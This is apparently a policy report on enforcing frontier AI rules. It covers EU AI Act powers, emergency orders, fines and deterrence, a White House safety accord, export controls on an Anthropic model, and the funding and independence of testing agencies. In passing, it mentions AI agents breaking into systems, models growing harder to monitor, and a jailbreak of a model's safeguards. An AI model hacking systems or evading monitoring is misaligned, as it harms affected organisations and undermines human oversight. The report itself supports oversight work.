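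The council can only recommend action on risks that run through a whole market. The responsible regulator must adopt the recommendation or explain within 90 days why it won't. Money market funds, which people use almost like bank accounts, suffered a run in 2008. In 2012, the SEC's chair couldn't get a majority of her commission to support reform, and the council then published draft recommendations. The SEC returned to the issue and adopted a reform in 2014, so the council's pressure probably helped. But this was six years after the run, and the Federal Reserve still had to step in when investors pulled out of some of the funds again in March 2020.

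The council's members have good reason to be cautious with each other. A regulator that votes to criticise another's work this year may have its own work criticised next year, and each member represents an agency with its own powers, budget and critics in Congress. In 2016 the GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the council's authority matched its mission.

The Super Intelligence Force has even less authority than this council, since no statute requires agencies to respond to its recommendations. Congress could give a lead agency for AI the council's power to make other agencies adopt a recommendation or explain why they won't, perhaps within 30 days, and make their replies public except for classified details. For urgent dangers, the law would also have to name one official to settle disagreements between agencies.

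## Powers to act when a developer falls short

Coordination relies mostly on advice. Advice was enough to get ChatGPT Agent fixed, but it works less well when a fix would cost a developer months of sales. A lead agency that can only advise has little influence in such cases, so it needs some power to order changes, impose fines or halt a model's deployment.

### From advice to suspension

The best-known way of arranging such powers is the pyramid of sanctions that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation*, where they also developed enforced self-regulation. Persuasion is at the base of the pyramid, and the loss of the right to operate is at the top.

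If a developer promised to test every model for whether it could help someone make biological weapons, then released one without the test, an official would first call the company, explain the problem and offer advice. If the company still didn't act, the agency would send a formal warning, then order it to run the test by a set date, then fine it. The agency would suspend the model only if all of this failed. These steps form a pyramid, with advice at the wide base because most disputes should end there. Once the company cooperated, the agency would go back to giving advice, so the company would always be better off cooperating.

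If an agency's first response is a fine, companies learn to call their lawyers and share as little as possible. That would hurt an AI agency badly, since it gets much of its information from developers. But if it never fines anyone, the least careful company can ignore it. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that an agency is weak if its only sanction is a drastic one. Nobody would believe a threat to shut off a model with 100 million users over a late report, but they would believe a threat of a fine.

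In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that in the year after an American state fined one pulp or paper mill, violations at mills across the state fell by about two-thirds, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Frontier developers watch each other closely, so a fine against one would probably get the attention of all of them.

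A severe sanction does little if officials never use it. A 1977 law let American mine inspectors order miners out of an area after each new serious violation if the mine had a pattern of them. The mine safety agency had never used this power by April 2010, when an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Inspectors had issued more than 500 citations and orders there the year before. The company contested many of them, and a computer error kept the mine off the list of mines to be warned.

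Robert Baldwin and Julia Black point out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalating step by step may not suit catastrophic risks, where a regulator may have to start with its strongest measures. An agency can send three letters about a late report before doing anything more, but it has to act immediately if a model is breaking into hospital networks. The law therefore has to let the agency skip steps and specify when it may do so.

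### Three ladders

| Step | EU | California and New York | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | Compulsory requests; evaluation of the model | Published frameworks and incident reports | Continuous examinations and quarterly filings |
| Require a fix | Corrective measures | Action against an incomplete framework | Binding standards; a halt while a safeguard is in dispute |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Left to the statute |
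| Stop a model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | No general power | Emergency order |

The strongest sanctions in California and New York are mild. Their attorneys general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but neither law gives officials a general power to keep a dangerous model off the market. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that California's law covers in full, and a far smaller share for the largest. The publicity from a lawsuit could hurt a developer more than the fine.

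The EU has the most complete set of escalating powers in force, starting with requests for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before sending a request, but the developer "shall supply" the information requested. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

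The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger, so the 3 per cent limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaching the safety rules, ignoring a request and obstructing an evaluation, so a developer can be fined as much for refusing to answer as for the breach it might be hiding.

### How the EU has used its powers

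The Commission has escalated slowly so far. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their models' break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At the end of July, officials said they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The Office asked more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data about those summaries and about copyright. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor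 their models in use.

Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the break-ins voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Constantin (2026) cites this report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not verified it. In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November the Commission was still gathering information and had announced no fine.

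One reason for caution is that the Act's exemption for research and testing may cover these incidents, according to lawyers Constantin cites. If the Commission fined OpenAI now and lost in court, every developer would know that the regulator could not act on its internal tests. A request for information tests the same legal question with much less risk.

Campaigners fear that if the Commission starts out cautious, it will stay that way. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". An open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to use the full range of enforcement steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The paper-mill results give the campaigners some support, since they suggest that developers will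 learn more from one fine than from many letters. But the Commission also faces pressure from the US. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

An evaluation would be a sensible next step. It doesn't require a finding of guilt, and it would show whether the AI Office can get working access to a model when the developer would rather send documents.

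### An order that lasts 72 hours

ARI's emergency power is for dangers too urgent to address with fines. Only senior officials in offices named by the statute could use it, with advice from technical staff. These officials could halt a model's development, its use inside the company or its release. They could also require a particular safeguard or recall a model already in service.

The order would take effect immediately. If the government asked a court for an extension within the 72 hours, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request on an expedited schedule. It would still lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. Either side could appeal the decision.

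These limits are strict by American standards. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order lasting up to 14 days without hearing the other side. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out until the danger has passed, and the company has to appeal if it disagrees. But a mine inspector can usually point to physical evidence, such as gas or a cracked roof, while officials who stop an AI model may be relying on a disputed test and might have political reasons to target its developer.

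Some mistaken orders would do much more harm than others. A company can resume a training run from a saved copy, so a three-day halt mostly leaves computers idle. Recalling a model that hospitals and banks use every hour would disrupt thousands of organisations. The statute could therefore require stronger evidence for a recall than for a pause in training.

ARI doesn't say whether officials could issue a second order when the first one lapses. If they could, they might keep a model off the market for months without review by a judge, so the law should require new evidence for a new order. ARI also doesn't say how long the court would have to rule. If it had a week and the case depended on classified tests, the order could lapse because the judge hadn't finished reviewing them. The law could let the court grant itself one short extension.

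The government would also need its evidence ready before it acted, because three days is too short to start testing a model. ARI's examiners would help, since they would have to report any imminent risk of severe harm as soon as they saw it.

### When a fine changes a developer's mind

A company that cares only about money will comply if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what it would gain by not complying. The economist Gary Becker developed this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

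A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion would face a maximum EU fine of 3 per cent of that, or $1.2 billion. If the developer sees a 25 per cent chance of paying it, the expected cost is $300 million.

If complying means two more months of tests on a model that would earn $250 million a month, skipping them gains the developer $500 million, so the fine alone won't deter it. The fine would work only if the chance of paying it rose above about 42 per cent or the delay were shorter than about five weeks.

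Reputation and liability can make up the difference. Suppose exposure would cost the developer $600 million in lost customers and staff, and skipping the tests adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident for which courts would make it pay $8 billion.

| Consequence of skipping the tests | Calculation | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 25% × $1.2 billion | $300 million |
| Lost customers and staff | 25% × $600 million | $150 million |
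| Damages | 1% × $8 billion | $80 million |
| **Total cost** | | **$530 million** |
| **Gain from an earlier release** | 2 × $250 million | **$500 million** |

The developer now has a narrow reason to run the tests, but small changes could remove it. The 3 per cent is the maximum fine, and a fine one-third that size would lower the total cost to $330 million. Fines also come late. The European Commission opened its case on Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. A company that discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year would treat a $1.2 billion fine due in seven years as a cost of about $616 million today.

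Reputational damage may add less to legal penalties than the table assumes. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, found that companies caught misstating their accounts lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But a 2005 study by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that when companies broke environmental laws, their share value fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, with little sign of further damage. Investors leave a company that lied to them, but the people harmed by pollution often aren't the polluter's customers. A developer whose chatbot leaks users' data is like the company that misstated its accounts, while one that takes a small risk of a pandemic is more like the polluter, since many of the people it endangers aren't its customers.

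An agency can respond by raising the fine or the chance of catching a breach. If examiners inside the company raised the chance from 25 to 60 per cent, the expected fine would rise from $300 million to $720 million without changing the law. Checks and sanctions therefore work much better together, and a large fine does little to deter a company that nobody inspects.

Today's American penalties are too small to matter in this example, since even a $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would offset only 0.2 per cent of the developer's gain. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would allow up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At that maximum rate, one violation lasting the full two months would cost about $15 million. Daily penalties are still a good idea because they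 grow with the length of the breach, but the rate would have to be more than 30 times higher to cancel the gain here.

Suspension works differently because it removes the developer's gain. If an agency can hold back the model until the developer runs the missing tests, skipping them no longer saves two months. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the EU's first year of enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a single fine.

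The cost of an order to our developer depends on how many models it covers. If the developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, keeping only the new model out of that market would cost it about $50 million a month, and its losses would take two years to match the maximum fine. If the order covered all its models, its losses would reach that amount within a few months, assuming the developer keeps half its turnover as profit. Officials would find the broader order much harder to justify, because it would also cut off every European customer.

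### The White House accord

The United States has no federal ladder of enforcement powers for frontier AI. Instead, the White House got six companies to sign a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

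The accord describes four layers of control. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and ensures they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. Fourth, an independent board committee receives everyone's reports and ensures the company fixes the problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

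Officials from the Super Intelligence Force and the companies set dates for some of this on 3 December, which CNA reports in detail.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
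| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance |

As reported, neither the accord nor the December statement sets any consequence for missing a deadline. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no detailed standard for what auditors must test. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a friendly firm for a short review. The deadlines don't apply to companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

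Companies still face some pressure to meet the accord. Journalists can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. If a company falsely claims to have met the accord, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. Signatories will also remember that the administration has shown it can restrict a model when it wants to.

The best defence of the accord is that the White House got all the signatories to accept outside audits and board oversight in one day, when Congress might have taken years to require them. Zuckerberg, who had opposed the Treasury's plan for an industry regulator, called the accord "a significant positive step". Because the accord prescribes no technical safeguards, it won't go out of date quickly. If the audits work, Congress can draw on that experience to write them into law.

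The chemical industry's experience with self-regulation is discouraging. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside checks and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies that hadn't joined. Membership may have given poor performers a respectable label without making them change. The accord does at least include outside auditors.

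*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored 16 AI companies on how well they had kept the commitments they made to the Biden administration from 2023. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent. The scores rely on what companies disclose, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would score badly. Even so, outsiders couldn't confirm that the companies had done about half of what they promised.

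### Stopping one model at a time

The administration's action against Claude Fable 5 in June had the force that the accord lacks. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model, with extra safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. On 12 June, days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. The company shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

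According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a workaround. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the tip came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor that also sells its own models.

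The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again in late June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, Anthropic's offer included new filters for dangerous requests, though these would temporarily send some ordinary coding tasks to an older model. The company also promised the government access to models before release and information about jailbreaks, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

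Supporters of this approach can point out that the government acted within hours under an existing law, and that the public got stronger safeguards in less than three weeks. The EU, by contrast, had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only questions four months after their models' break-ins. Officials may also have had classified reasons they couldn't put in a letter. The White House's request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 avoided a public fight and let some customers use the model while officials looked at it.

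But a sanction deters companies only if they can tell what conduct will trigger it. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and others to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and it still had to suspend access to the model. Another developer could reasonably conclude that careful testing offers no protection from sanctions. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* quotes the company's warning that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The claim is self-interested, but Anthropic is probably right that no developer can yet make a model immune to every jailbreak.

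Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law governs who gets a technology, so the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while barring a French engineer at Anthropic from fixing it. Businesses that had built Fable into their products lost access to it overnight, even if all their staff were American.

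OpenAI said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". A request leaves even less of a record than an order. OpenAI had nothing to appeal, and outsiders couldn't see which customers officials had turned down or why.

Under ARI's rules, officials could still have stopped Fable on 12 June, but they would have had to let the model return unless they went to court by 5:21 p.m. on 15 June with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the evidence was a handful of minor flaws, which would hardly have met that standard. If officials knew of something worse, they could have shown it to the judge in private. If the judge agreed, Anthropic's rivals would at least have learned that a court had found the danger real.

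## Money, staff and political independence

The quality of an emergency order depends on the technical evidence behind it. To produce that evidence, an agency needs skilled people, computers, and managers who let staff report findings that a company or a president dislikes.

### Why an agency that doesn't do the work still needs experts

An agency that leaves safety work to developers spends much of its time reading their results, and untrained staff can misread them. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeds in only 5 per cent of attempts at a dangerous laboratory-planning task. An expert would ask how often an attacker could try, because someone who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt is independent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The expert would also ask whether the model could search the web during the test, since models often do better with tools.

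The agency should also repeat some of the tests. If a developer misreports 5 of its 100 results and the agency reruns 20 at random, it has about a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one false result. A small team can therefore discourage false reporting at a large company, provided its members can run the tests properly. Rerunning tests won't reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for, so the agency also needs people who can design new tests.

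NIST already does this for facial recognition. Brookings says the agency has tested facial recognition programs since 2017, ranking them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. Companies submit their programs voluntarily, and buyers can compare the results.

### What three agencies have to work with

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
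| Money | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Roughly $60–80 million a year, judging by press comparisons with CAISI | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff | 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety |
| Pay | Federal scales, with a general ceiling of $195,200 in 2025 | £65,000–£145,000 in 2025 adverts for researchers | EU scales; the first specialist posts in 2024 were for contract staff |
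| Computing | No share guaranteed by law | Priority access to public supercomputers, promised in 2023 | Can demand access to models; buys in outside testers |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | Set up by a Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act |

The British budget is uncertain. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has "almost six times" CAISI's funding. By either estimate, the United States, home to most frontier developers, spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

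Pay is a large part of the staffing problem. UK AISI's 2025 adverts offered its most senior researchers £145,000, more than half of it a "technical talent allowance" on top of an ordinary civil service salary. The institute has managed to hire senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Thomas uses $1 million as a benchmark salary for an industry body. An engineer who left a job at that salary would lose about four-fifths of it under the US federal pay ceiling.

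Congress could narrow this pay gap, though not close it. It already lets the SEC and the bank regulators set their own, higher pay scales. Other agencies can ask for "critical pay" of up to $250,600 (in 2025) for posts they can't otherwise fill. The government could also use the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to involve in testing, because their staff aren't civil servants or subject to federal pay scales.

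Testing AI agents also takes a lot of computing. If an agency runs 200 test tasks ten times each at $50 a run, testing one model costs $100,000, and testing 30 models a year costs $3 million, nearly a third of CAISI's budget. Developers can give testers free use of a model, but the testers then depend on the company for every extra run. Public supercomputers only partly solve this, because a developer that won't hand over a model's weights keeps the model on computers it controls. Public supercomputers help most with open-weight models and the testers' own tools.

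The AI Office has tried to make up for its small staff by hiring contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to build tests for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This brings in skills quickly, but the office still needs people who can judge the contractors' tests.

The AI Office has the most secure legal position. The Commission could reorganise it, but only EU legislators could take away the powers in the AI Act. British ministers could close UK AISI, and the Commerce Department could close CAISI, without repealing a law. The AI Office is still exposed to politics, because the Commission that would fine an American developer also negotiates trade with the United States.

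### CAISI's year

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He was out within four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's explanation that it decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still joining. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk the previous month.

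Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. In May the Commerce Department removed a section about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, Transformer reports. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes.

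Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, when the department confirmed it to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The administration gave no reason, but an official said the post had been interim from the start (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting head.

Members of Congress from both parties objected to CAISI's silence. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had written to two White House officials by 30 June, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), though the Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August. He argued in the *CAISI Letter* (2026) that publishing more of the center's research would help American companies that build models and tests. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August about CAISI's lack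 of a leader and its silence on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

It isn't clear whether CAISI had stopped publishing entirely. Khanna complained that it had stopped publishing information on content manipulation, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), by the Democrats on his committee. That suggests it was still publishing some assessments of Chinese models. But in November the Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research.

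The center's renaming to CAISSI in the autumn is weak evidence about its standing. An executive order had required the whole government to use the term "Super Intelligence", and the Pentagon renamed its own AI office on 13 November while keeping its programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported a more important change. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions. The center still had no permanent director.

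### Closer to power, or under its thumb?

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on dangers such as bioweapons, and that someone could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He fears this will overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

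Others think being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because its place in the Commerce Department seems to have given it little influence over the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. If the president's advisers had wanted its advice, the order on Fable might have been based on better evidence.

By November, though, the extra influence and money were only possibilities, while CAISI had already lost a director and much of its ability to speak publicly. The new reporting line can't have caused these losses, because they came before the reported request. CAISI was already vulnerable to political pressure because no law protected its director or its publications.

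An informal channel also makes interference harder to prove. If the Commerce Secretary orders the center to withhold a report, Congress can ask to see the order, but a phone call suggesting that testers "take another look" at an awkward finding may leave no record.

The Commerce Department has faced political interference before. In September 2019, President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the local weather office announced that it didn't. The department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then issued an unsigned statement criticising its own forecasters. A 2020 review found that NOAA's acting head had broken the agency's scientific integrity policy. Outsiders could see what had happened only because the forecasters had already published their announcement, a protection that AI testers would lack if their reports were never published.

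### Capture by industry and capture by politicians

Capture by industry biases an agency's judgement towards the companies it oversees, while capture by politicians biases it towards what a minister or president wants, which may be leniency for a friend or harshness for an enemy. The two can combine, as in the fear that the White House would mute findings to benefit the industry.

A lenient decision doesn't prove capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, warns that people often diagnose capture on weak evidence and that an industry's influence is usually partial. An agency may pass a dangerous model because its tests are poor. CAISI's silence could likewise have an undisclosed security reason. To show capture, an investigator would need evidence that someone's interests changed the result, such as a draft finding that disappeared after a call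 from the company.

Protecting an agency from capture by industry can make it more vulnerable to capture by politicians, and vice versa. An agency that takes no money from developers depends on politicians for its budget, while one funded by developers' fees may worry about upsetting the developers. Rules against hiring from industry keep out people sympathetic to the companies, but they also give officials an excuse to remove experts they dislike.

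### Moving between the agency and the companies

Most people who can test frontier models have worked for a developer or may want to. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other likely employers, so the prospect of a job seems to have affected their work before anyone made an offer.

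Future employers can also reward toughness. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC trial lawyers in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). Overall, their evidence suggested that the hope of a private job made lawyers more aggressive, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill, though there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. An AI developer might likewise hire a former tester for being tough or for being lenient, but a company that wants to find its own faults will prefer a tester who exposed them.

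A total ban on testers moving to AI companies would therefore do more harm than good, especially for an agency that can't match private salaries. A waiting period is more reasonable. The agency could bar testers from joining a company whose model they had examined in the past year, and pay part of their salary in the meantime. A much longer wait would be hard on testers, because their skills can go out of date after a year away from the field.

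Federal ethics rules generally already require a new official from industry to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year. Officials also may not work on matters that affect companies whose shares they own. CAISI could have applied those rules to Burns, had him sell any shares and let a deputy handle Anthropic's models. Removing a director for having worked at one disfavoured company goes beyond managing conflicts of interest, because it signals to the next candidate that political loyalties also count.

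Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to the agency, bring in current knowledge cheaply but tie the agency more closely to the employer. A developer's engineer on a six-month loan could show CAISI how companies actually monitor their agents. But the developer would still pay the engineer, who would learn how CAISI planned to test the developer's models and take that knowledge back.

Governments gain expertise when they borrow staff from industry, but the companies can exploit what those staff learn. In 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the four largest accountancy firms for lending staff to the Treasury to advise on new tax laws, then using that inside knowledge to help clients pay less tax.

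An agency could borrow staff from universities and nonprofits instead of AI developers, as US law already allows. If it needs a developer's engineers, it could let them help build measurement tools but not see test questions or results, or take part in decisions about any company. The agency should publish who lent each person and who pays them.

### Paying for the agency

A common fund reduces the risk that industry money will compromise a testing agency's independence. The law sets a formula for what every developer pays, and the agency spends the money without negotiating with any of them, so no developer could cut its bill by complaining about a bad result. If the agency cost $90 million a year and six developers split that equally, each would pay $15 million, a small sum compared with frontier companies' training budgets.

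The fund works only if companies can't choose their overseer. Before the 2008 crisis, American banks could switch federal supervisors by changing their legal form, and the supervisors depended on the fees banks paid. In 2007 the lender Countrywide moved to the small agency for savings banks that also oversaw AIG. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 per cent of that agency's income, and a US Senate investigation later found its supervision of the bank weak. An AI agency funded by six companies would depend even more on each of them, so the law would have to make payment compulsory and give companies no other agency to switch to.

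Fees can give companies influence over an agency even when they can't opt out of its oversight. American drug companies have paid the FDA to review their medicines since 1992, and fees now cover about two-thirds of that work. The money let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide much faster. In return, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees. These talks give companies a regular chance to press for faster reviews, though the fees don't buy approvals. An AI law could avoid this by making the fee permanent and leaving developers out of talks about how the agency spends it.

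The EU charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act, but the AI Act has no equivalent fee for developers. Such a fee needs careful drafting. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set the method for calculating them.

Secure funding doesn't protect an agency from its own political head. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve so that the bureau wouldn't need an annual vote, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, Russell Vought, who was also Trump's budget chief, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. An AI law could prevent this by requiring automatic transfers and a minimum number of tests by the agency.

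### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

For most of a century, Congress protected some regulators from presidents by having several commissioners with fixed, overlapping terms run them. A president could fire a commissioner only for cause, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

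In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who can fire them at will. That power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing companies for the government.

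The ruling concerned only the FTC, but CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* counts more than two dozen agencies with similar protections. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) lists agencies that the dissent considers at risk, including the SEC, which supervises FINRA; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants; and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees grid standards. A new AI regulator modeled on any of them would probably not get the independence they were designed to have.

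The Federal Reserve may be an exception. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the Fed's distinct history. The National Law Review considers the question unresolved. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes a narrower ruling that let Governor Lisa Cook stay while her case continued. A new AI agency could hardly claim the same history on any of these accounts.

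The Court's majority argued that a president who can fire officials is accountable for them to voters. This argument has some force for AI, where an unelected board might otherwise halt a major industry. But voters can hold a president to account for a suppressed safety report only if they learn it exists.

No statute protected Burns or Fall, so the ruling doesn't explain what happened to CAISI, but it does limit what Congress can now do to prevent a repeat. Under the ruling, Congress may still be able to protect an agency's leaders from the president if the agency "exercises no part of the executive power". A body that only tested models by agreement and published its results might qualify, although no court has decided this. The argument would become much weaker if Congress gave the body more power over companies, for example by making the tests compulsory or letting it block models.

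The Court also left open whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under an agency head. A law could therefore try to protect a chief tester who works under a politically appointed director, but relying on that alone would be unwise.

### What a statute can still do

Congress still has other tools, according to the Congressional Research Service. It can require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders, and it can require a quorum or a supermajority vote before the agency acts. If an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, a rule requiring four votes would prevent either party from acting alone. But the president could fire the two opposition members, leaving the commission with too few members to act.

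Quorum rules can paralyze an agency. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and built up a backlog of about 3,800 cases. Quorums and supermajorities therefore suit decisions that can wait, such as changing a safety standard, but would be too slow for an emergency order.

Brookings called in 2025 for a statute that would make the testing agency permanent and fund well-paid, nonpartisan experts. MeriTalk reports that Representative Jay Obernolte wants to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST. A statute can make it unlawful to close the center without another vote in Congress, and it can list the dangers the center must test for so that officials can't quietly drop one. It can't stop a president from choosing a weak director.

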